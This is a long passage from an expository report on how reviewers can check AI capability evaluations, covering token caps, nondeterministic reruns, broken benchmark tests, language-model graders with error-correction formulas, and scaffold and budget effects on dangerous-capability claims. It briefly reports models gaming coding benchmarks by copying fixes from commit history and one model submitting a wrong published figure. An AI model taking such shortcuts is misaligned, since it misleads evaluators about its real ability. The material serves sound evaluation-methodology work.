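Token limits can hide ability in the same way. AISI caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and also solved the sixth every time when the cap was removed. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the network simulations and expects scores would keep rising beyond that. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a claim that a model can't do something has to be tested with the budget an attacker could afford.

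Evaluators don't control every setting. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, notes that some of the agent tools used on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fix or adjust reasoning effort in ways evaluators can't see or correct. The log might list the effort as "high" when the tool used a different level. The token counts in the transcripts would be better evidence of the actual effort, as they were when AISI found models that barely reasoned.

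Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the agent's computer alone can shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between leading models. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources. The setup with the most resources scored 6 points above the one with the least, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Raising resources to about three times the specified amount mostly prevented spurious crashes, and raising them further helped agents solve problems they otherwise couldn't. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate its time, processor and memory limits, which reduced time-outs and errors.

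### Why the same settings can give different outputs

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. It should write the same text on every run, but rounding often prevents this. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

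Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the batch size varies with the load on the server, and the output varies with it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the arithmetic can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this variation because it controls only the random draws. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds still produced occasional differences, concentrated at a few positions in the text.

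A tiny numerical difference can change a model's output when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model chose between "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so the rest of the text continued from a different word.

Yuan and colleagues measured how scores varied when they ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which is fewer than three of the contest's 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. At 32-bit precision,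 the standard deviation was zero on the contest and 0.12 points on the larger set.

Reviewers with their own servers can remove most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program that makes results independent of the batch and accepts a seed for each request, so even random sampling is repeatable. Serving this way is about 34% slower on average. Customers of a commercial service can use it only if the provider offers it.

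### How far identical runs differ

Small differences between agent runs grow because each action changes what the agent sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. The best and worst of ten identical passes through the benchmark scored 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the model, scaffold and temperature. Temperature 0 didn't shrink the spread. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

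A model can get the same total score in two runs while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of computer use, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of two identical runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared a coding model working alone on web development tasks with the same model receiving feedback from a simulated user, who stepped in only after the first attempt had failed. The first attempts should therefore have matched, especially at temperature 0, but 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail.

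Other tests give nearly the same result on every run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra with five seeds on 50 computer-use tasks. The model earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, never did on six, and varied on only two. A model's score can be stable even when its text differs between runs, provided most tasks are either well within its ability or well beyond it.

If a model solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent, the variance of the total number of successes is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all runs. A task that the model always or never solves adds nothing to the variance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example in which a small coding agent solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another. Across both sessions, it failed all eight attempts on 83 of the 128 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10. The standard deviation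 of the success rate in a session is 1.75 percentage points if every run is assumed equally likely to succeed, but 1.01 when estimated from the results for each task.

In the invented network-attack test, the developer's model succeeded in 60 of 400 runs. How a reviewer should read a rerun depends on how those successes were spread across the tasks. If every task had a 15% chance of success, the standard deviation would be √(400 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 7 runs, and a total of 68 in the rerun would be unremarkable. But the same total would be surprising if the model had first solved six tasks in all ten attempts and the other 34 never, then in the rerun solved the same six every time and succeeded in eight runs on the other 34. If the model and settings were unchanged, each of those eight successes would have been equally likely to occur in either set of runs. The chance that all eight occurred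 in the rerun would be at most 1 in 256, so the reviewer should look for a difference in the model or the settings.

### When the official records and the rerun disagree

Batzner and colleagues reran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that publishes detailed results for many models. They compared their scores with HELM's question by question, matching questions by a hash of the prompt and reference answer. They found three main kinds of disagreement.

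On WikiFact, which tests factual knowledge, the scores agreed on about 92% of the comparisons for each model. The recipe uses a temperature of 1.0, so two runs can differ by chance. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% when p is one half and 92% when p is about 4%, so the 92% agreement could come from questions that the models nearly always got wrong. Batzner and colleagues consider the result consistent with chance, though the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable because the official records kept one answer per question and the reruns kept five.

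Chance can't explain the gap between Pythia's official score and its rerun score on a synthetic reasoning benchmark. The official records contain empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced text and some correct answers. The recipe set the temperature to 0 and ended each answer at the first line break. HELM had sent the official requests through a commercial provider whose replies began with a line break, so the software trimmed every reply to nothing. The rerun served the model with a different program. Anyone reading only the official score would have concluded that Pythia had no ability on this benchmark.

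The Entity-Matching benchmark could not be compared because the two sides had no examples in common, even though each had 1,000 examples with identical ID numbers, the same recipe and the same seed. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data-processing library, had changed the row order, so the same seed selected different examples. Matching them by ID number would have paired unrelated questions and made the models' answers appear to disagree severely.

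Some smaller differences remain unexplained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspect that the software and hardware used to run the model caused them, but they can't tell from the records whether the cause was instead a difference in the checkpoint, precision or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). With a hash of the weights and a full description of the server, they could have ruled out several of these explanations.

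### What makes a rerun a fair check

Differences in settings can change a score far more than chance does. In the invented claim, the score is 10 points below the danger threshold, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points. Changing the temperature moved DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points, and changing the computing resources moved Anthropic's scores by 6.

To rerun the evaluation fairly, a reviewer therefore needs a record of the checkpoint, the system prompt, the safeguards in force and how the testers removed any others. The record should also include the temperature, top-p, token limits, reasoning effort, context handling, time limits, machine resources and number of runs. The reviewer should match all of these, or change one deliberately and report it. The testers should also record the provider, serving software, precision, hardware, batch size and seed. A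 reviewer who uses a commercial service can't control most of these, but they help explain a mismatch, as the provider did for Pythia's empty answers. Library versions should be recorded too, given what happened to Entity-Matching.

A reviewer can reasonably expect exact agreement only if the tests are self-contained and the reviewer controls the server, has the same weights and software, and uses a method that makes the arithmetic repeatable. For hosted models, and for agents that work on live machines, the reviewer can check only whether the two sets of results plausibly come from the same distribution. The reviewer should decide before starting how many runs to make and how large a gap would count against the claim, and should compare results task by task as well as in total.

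Salunkhe and colleagues make the same distinction between regrading their runs and reproducing them. Their agents sample their text and act on a live machine, so "a rerun does not recover our transcripts turn for turn." They released the logs and outputs of each run, which others can use to repeat the grading. They also report that 76 of their 400 runs followed the right method but missed the published number, and that they can't tell whether agent errors or the seed and hardware were the cause.

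Even their grading is only loosely repeatable, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, assigned the scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that people who use models as judges often assume greedy decoding gives the same verdict every time, an assumption that batching also undermines. A reviewer who regrades with a model should run the grader more than once and count how many verdicts change.

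## Tasks, harness and grading code

A reviewer with the right checkpoint and settings also needs the tasks, the software that ran them and the rules for scoring each attempt as a pass or a fail. These parts contain more mistakes than most readers of a model report would guess. In 2026, audits found serious faults in three well-known benchmarks, and most of the faults caused correct work to be scored as a failure.

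### The parts of a test

| Part | What it settles | What a reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text and files | What the model knew at the start | Judge whether anyone could have solved the task from that information |
| Container image (a packaged copy of the task's files, programs and operating system) | What machine the agent worked on | Rerun the task, or run unit tests on stored code |
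| Tools and network rules | What the agent could do and look up | Tell whether the agent could have copied an answer |
| Harness version | Prompt format, limits and scoring rules | Explain why two scores for one model differ |
| Answer key or unit tests | What counted as correct | Regrade, or find correct answers that the test rejected |
| Rubric, judge prompt and judge model version | How a language model assigned the grades | Regrade, or measure the judge's error rate |

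Some evaluators publish most of this. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt, links to the code and lists eight software libraries with their exact versions. A model may use up to a million tokens, must answer once it reaches 660,000, and gets 30 seconds for each piece of code it runs. It submits a short Python function, which the harness runs to get the answer. A reader could rebuild this setup but not most of the questions and answers, because Epoch keeps all but twelve problems private.

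The container matters most when an agent works on real software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch removes the human fix from the benchmark's containers by deleting the version history after the date of the bug report, and that it blocks network access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, from its rankings after finding that models copied fixes from the commit history. A reviewer can check for this in minutes with the container image, but can't check with the task text alone.

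Results reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tests. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2026, Epoch overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It changed the version number to 2.0.0, reran key models and removed older results from its default graph. Without the version number, anyone comparing old and new scores would have mistaken the upgrade for progress by the models.

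A new evaluator can test its set-up by trying to reproduce a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, describes how it first reproduced the figures OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, using the same coding agent. Early large runs also exposed faults in the evaluation framework, and CAIS contributed fixes. This kind of check is possible only when the developer has named its agent and the benchmark is public, and neither is usual for tests of dangerous abilities.

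### One model, two scores

The best-known case of a harness changing a score dates from 2023. Batzner and colleagues recount that LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 under one harness and 48.8 under another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The weights and questions were the same.

Readers noticed that Hugging Face's public leaderboard showed a much lower MMLU score than Meta's paper. In a discussion on the site, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one participant pointed out that Meta's researchers had used custom prompts without disclosing them. Nobody outside Meta could therefore repeat Meta's test exactly. Another participant ran the test with HELM, Stanford's harness, and got close to the published score.

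Hugging Face ran three implementations of MMLU on the same models. The implementations gave very different scores and, as Analytics India Magazine reported, even ranked the models differently. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* identifies the exact code commit of the harnesses it compared, so others can fetch the same software.

Even on a multiple-choice test, a harness can read the model's answer in several ways. It can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, have the model write a reply and search it for a letter, or compare the probabilities of the complete answer texts. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives B the highest probability of the four letters but is even more likely to begin its reply with "The". It passes under the first method but may fail under the second.

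Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports a rerun of major models with the same five worked examples per subject and the same prompts, with an exception for Claude. The team released every raw prompt and prediction and compared its scores with the developers' own. A critic who disagreed with the scoring rule could therefore apply a different one to the same outputs.

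### Audits that found broken tests

Each task in SWE-bench Verified consists of a bug report and a copy of the code from before the fix. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. The grader runs tests that should pass only once the bug is fixed and tests that check that the patch broke nothing else, and the patch must pass all of them.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems:

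- Tests for 35.5% demanded a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name crashed the tests.
- Tests for 18.8% checked for features outside the task. One original change to a mathematics library had fixed three bugs, and the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.
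- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Auditors needed four artefacts to find these faults: the task descriptions, the test code, the original code changes and the outputs of repeated runs. They used the run outputs to decide where to look. The test for the type-hint task looks reasonable until someone compares it with the description and sees which line makes correct solutions fail.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500 even if the unaudited ones are all sound. That is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated. The selection also skews the audit towards tests that are too strict, because o3 would pass every time if a test were too lax to catch a bad patch, and the auditors would never see the problem.

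Contamination partly hid the faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning text shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Without that text, an evaluator would have counted the success as skill rather than memory.

**SWE-Bench Pro.** OpenAI recommended this benchmark as the replacement, then audited it and retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Agents with access to each task's code and environment then investigated the flagged tasks, ran tests and looked at common failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found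 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the agents' analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements or misled the model, but other tests let incomplete fixes pass. The best score on the benchmark was 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. The agents' review classed only 4.1% of tasks as "too lax", so models must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or prompts, by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering the original fix. A reviewer therefore can't correct a reported score simply by adding points back.

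Outsiders could audit this benchmark too, because its tasks and tests are public. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of the whole set by one person, who judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That person reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

**FrontierMath.** In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. Strong models later produced correct answers that the grader rejected. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, gave that model and four other entries the credit they had earned, and updated the scores.

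On May 11, 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these errors were real and said a full human review would follow. On June 12, it released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while model rankings stayed similar.

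Reviewers of such a benchmark need the problem statements, the answer keys and the scripts that check answers. Epoch holds all three, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. Keeping the problems secret protects them from contamination, but it also meant no outsider could find the errors.

FrontierMath's rankings survived because the same wrong answer keys penalized every model, but shared errors still matter when scores are compared with a danger threshold. If a test understates every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays correct, but a model above the threshold can appear to be below it. OpenAI makes this connection itself, since it uses capability measurements in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities.

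### Language models as graders

Unit tests and answer keys work when code can recognize success. Many safety tests depend on judgments that code can't make, such as whether a reply would help someone build a weapon or whether the model really refused. Evaluators usually leave these to another language model, often called a judge, which receives the task, the response and a rubric and returns a label or a score. Changing the judge's prompt or version can change the grades, so the record should include both.

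Studies from 2025 and 2026 compared such judges with people on safety tests:

- *SARSteer* (2025) tests a defense for models that accept spoken input. Human reviewers and the judge both labeled 500 responses as safe or unsafe. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 that people called unsafe, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legal.
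- In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labeled 270 responses and the judge matched them on 234. It missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones.
- *Chain of Risk* (2026) used three human annotators and two judges on 80 samples. The judges gave exactly the same score as a person, on a scale from 1 to 5, 84.7% of the time for reasoning text and 86.7% for final answers. On the simpler safe-or-unsafe label, kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.71 and 0.74. The judges' scores correlated with people's at least as well as people's did with one another.

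Published error rates need to be read with care because researchers calculate them in different ways. *Safe in the Future* gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten. But the 26 missed violations are 9.6% of all 270 responses, not of the unsafe ones. The reported precision implies that about 194 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed 13% of them. Likewise, it wrongly flagged 13% of the safe responses, not 3.7%. Readers can calculate these rates from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, but with only the percentages they could easily use the wrong figure.

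In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses, but kappa was only 0.67 because unsafe answers were rare. One judge flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19. These figures imply that both judges flagged only 14 of the 26 responses that at least one called unsafe. Because the two totals are close, the average is more trustworthy than the individual verdicts. The researchers also had a person label 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels.

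Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violent content. Agreement measured on violent content is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge grades technical help with a pathogen.

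### Correcting for grader error

If evaluators know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. **Sensitivity** is the share of truly successful runs that the grader marks as successes, and **specificity** is the share of truly failed runs that it marks as failures. Both are 1 for a perfect grader.

Reported successes come from two sources. If the true rate is t, the grader correctly passes a share sensitivity × t of all runs, and it wrongly passes (1 − specificity) × (1 − t). Adding the two gives the observed rate, and solving for t gives

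true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. Both papers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of runs labeled by both people and the grader.

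Suppose the grader in the invented network-attack test accepts no wrong solutions but rejects 40% of correct ones, as an overly strict unit test would. Specificity is then 1 and sensitivity is 0.6. With an observed rate of 15%, the true rate is (0.15 + 1 − 1) / (0.6 + 1 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.6 = 25%, which equals the danger threshold. The model succeeded in 100 of the 400 runs, and the grader missed 40 of those successes.

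Errors in the tasks and the grader add up. If 16 of the 40 invented tasks were also impossible, the 100 true successes would come from 240 valid runs, a rate of 42%.

A grader that passes failed attempts makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If it passes every success and 10% of failures, a reported success rate of 15% means a true rate of about 5.6%.

The same judge can overstate one model's rate of unsafe responses and understate another's. *Safe in the Future* treats its reported rates as lower bounds because its judge missed more unsafe responses than it wrongly flagged safe ones. But with sensitivity and specificity both near 87%, the judge understates the rate only when more than half of the responses are unsafe. When unsafe responses are rare, it wrongly flags more responses than it misses, and it would flag about 13% of the responses from a model that never gave an unsafe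 one.

The formula has several weak points that a reviewer should check.

A small calibration set gives an imprecise estimate of the grader's sensitivity. Suppose people label a random 80 of the invented runs and find 20 true successes, of which the grader had accepted 12. The estimated sensitivity is again 0.6, but with only 20 successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.78. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The developer would need to label many more successful runs to show that the model's success rate is below 25%.

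Poor graders make the formula unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, shrinks towards zero as the grader gets closer to guessing. With both at 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. An observed rate of 15% would give a negative corrected rate, so the estimated error rates can't be right for those runs.

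A judge's error rate on one model's output may not hold for another's. The same study notes that reusing a calibration set assumes the judge errs equally often on each model's output. The false alarms in *SARSteer* give reason to doubt this, because they came from refusals followed by an explanation. A model that explains its refusals would trigger more of them than a model that refuses in one sentence. Evaluators should label a fresh sample of output from each model whose score matters.

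The formula corrects only the average. If a task's unit test requires a certain function name, it rejects nearly every correct solution to that task and has no effect on other tasks. If the evaluator reports the share of tasks solved at least once, the formula doesn't apply, and somebody has to repair the test and regrade that task's runs.

### Regrading without the model

A grader works only on what the model produced, such as a patch or an answer. Evaluators who keep these outputs can therefore fix a faulty test and regrade old runs without running the model again, even after the developer has withdrawn it. Any change in the score then comes from the new grading, not from random variation in the model's output.

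METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how much can be learned from stored outputs. METR took patches by five models from Epoch's published runs, without calling the models itself. It asked four maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept in three of the benchmark's projects, to review 296 of the patches as they would any proposed change. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

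The unit tests gave scores about 24 points higher than the maintainers did, after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points. Human graders are evidently noisy too, and a correction formula that treats their labels as the truth inherits that noise.

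METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked ability. Many of the rejected patches fixed the bug but were badly written, and the models had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would. A regrade shows only whether the work meets the new grader's standard. A maintainer's standard would be wrong for a hacking test, where an ugly exploit works as well as a neat one.

Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the unit tests had rejected, covering 27 bugs, and found valid patches for only one bug. OpenAI found that most of the problems it audited had unfair tests, but the two studies measured different things. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, and picked problems that a strong model kept failing. METR asked whether the tests had rejected patches that a maintainer would accept, which is a stricter standard than working code. A reviewer who wants to correct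 a score needs METR's kind of evidence, but from a larger sample and with the evaluation's own definition of success.

Evaluators have to store more than the final text to make regrading possible. Batzner and colleagues propose a format with an optional file that records the prompt, output, reference answer and score for each question, plus tool calls for agents. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* distinguishes the original question from the input the model received, which is useful because a harness may reword or reformat the question. For coding agents, a reviewer also needs the final patch and the container image for running the tests.

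Regrading can fix a wrong answer key because the old answers are still good evidence, so Epoch could credit GPT-5.2 Pro without a new run. If the question was wrong, only a rerun will show how the model does on the corrected version. A rerun is also needed if the task omitted a requirement. Loosening the test gives credit to models that solved the task as written, but it doesn't show whether they would have met the requirement if the task had stated it.

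## Scaffolding and elicitation effort

Even with sound tasks and fair grading, a test shows only how well a model did with the testers' set-up. A claim that the model "cannot" do something also covers set-ups with better prompts, better tools and larger budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that if a capability claim doesn't describe the elicitation behind it, it applies only to one testing configuration.

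If the testers in the invented network-attack test tried only one prompt, the 15% success rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. It would be much better evidence if five engineers had spent a month trying to raise the score and still got 15%.

Reports often don't document elicitation effort. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared what eight developers disclose about elicitation for a recent model and found nothing for five of them: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting, but doesn't specify which evaluations used which. The shared reporting format that Batzner and colleagues propose has no block for elicitation effort, and the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, leaves scaffold design to other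 texts.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest recent measurement of how much of a model's ability a test set-up can hide. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

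| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so higher spending doesn't explain the difference.

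OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. The model scored 7.8%, which looked odd for a system that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished long video games. OpenAI's staff read some of its attempts and saw that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gains from higher scores and sells the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

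ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because giving every company's model the same minimal interface allows a fair comparison. It now reports both results. But a danger test is meant to measure what an attacker could get, and an attacker has no reason to treat providers equally or to avoid retained reasoning and compaction, which are ordinary features of OpenAI's service. A 62.7% from the Standard harness would therefore be useless as evidence that Astra fails on a third of such games.

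Readers also lose track of which harness produced which score. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses.

### One scaffold, two models

A scaffold that suits one model may not suit the next. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. The team that runs its leaderboard built a scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. In December 2025, Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, submitted results that used Anthropic's Claude Code instead. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores:

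| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 looked weaker than Opus 4.1 on the CORE-Agent scores alone. The team is unsure why Claude Code helped the newer model so much. Anthropic may have tuned its later models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have begun to hinder stronger models.

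The drop for Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence than the rise for Opus 4.5. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, each of these scores comes from a single run. The drop is four tasks out of 45, which chance could easily produce, whereas the rise is 16 tasks.

A later study gives firmer evidence that the best scaffold depends on the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark's faulty tasks, added new ones and tried several scaffolds on the resulting 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with CORE-Agent, at 100%, against 92.3% with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored lowest with CORE-Agent, at 51.3%, against 94.9% with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code. That gap is far smaller than the 36 points on the original benchmark, so some of the original gap probably came from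 the tasks and their grading.

The transcripts show how a scaffold fault can be mistaken for a model's inability. On one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the paper's published result, and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 hit broken links on the same task, replaced them and passed. GPT-5.4 also passed the task when it used Codex CLI instead of CORE-Agent.

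Scaffolds with equal total scores can still differ on individual tasks. Opus 4.5 got 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, another coding scaffold, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For every task, Opus 4.5 succeeded with at least one scaffold, and so did GPT-5.4. This is partly because they had several attempts, but a single failure on this benchmark still doesn't show that either model can't do the task.

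Better-known scaffolds don't always improve results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two tools with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR randomly resampled its results many times. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, in 50.7% of the resamples. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate Triframe in only 14.5%. METR cautions that its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and that both tools were built for use with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond.

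Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard but made no measurable difference on METR's tasks. The most likely reason is that METR's scaffold was already good enough and CORE-Agent wasn't. Nobody can tell from one score with one scaffold whether that scaffold was good enough.

### Budget as a form of effort

Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping runs too soon. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave recent models far larger token budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

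Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so AISI's example implies a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the invented developer had capped runs at 2.5 million tokens and its model improved at that rate, raising the cap to about 9 million would raise the score from 15% to 25%. Even with the 50-million cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

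UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats an agent's ability as a function of its token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same success rate on tasks of about four hours.

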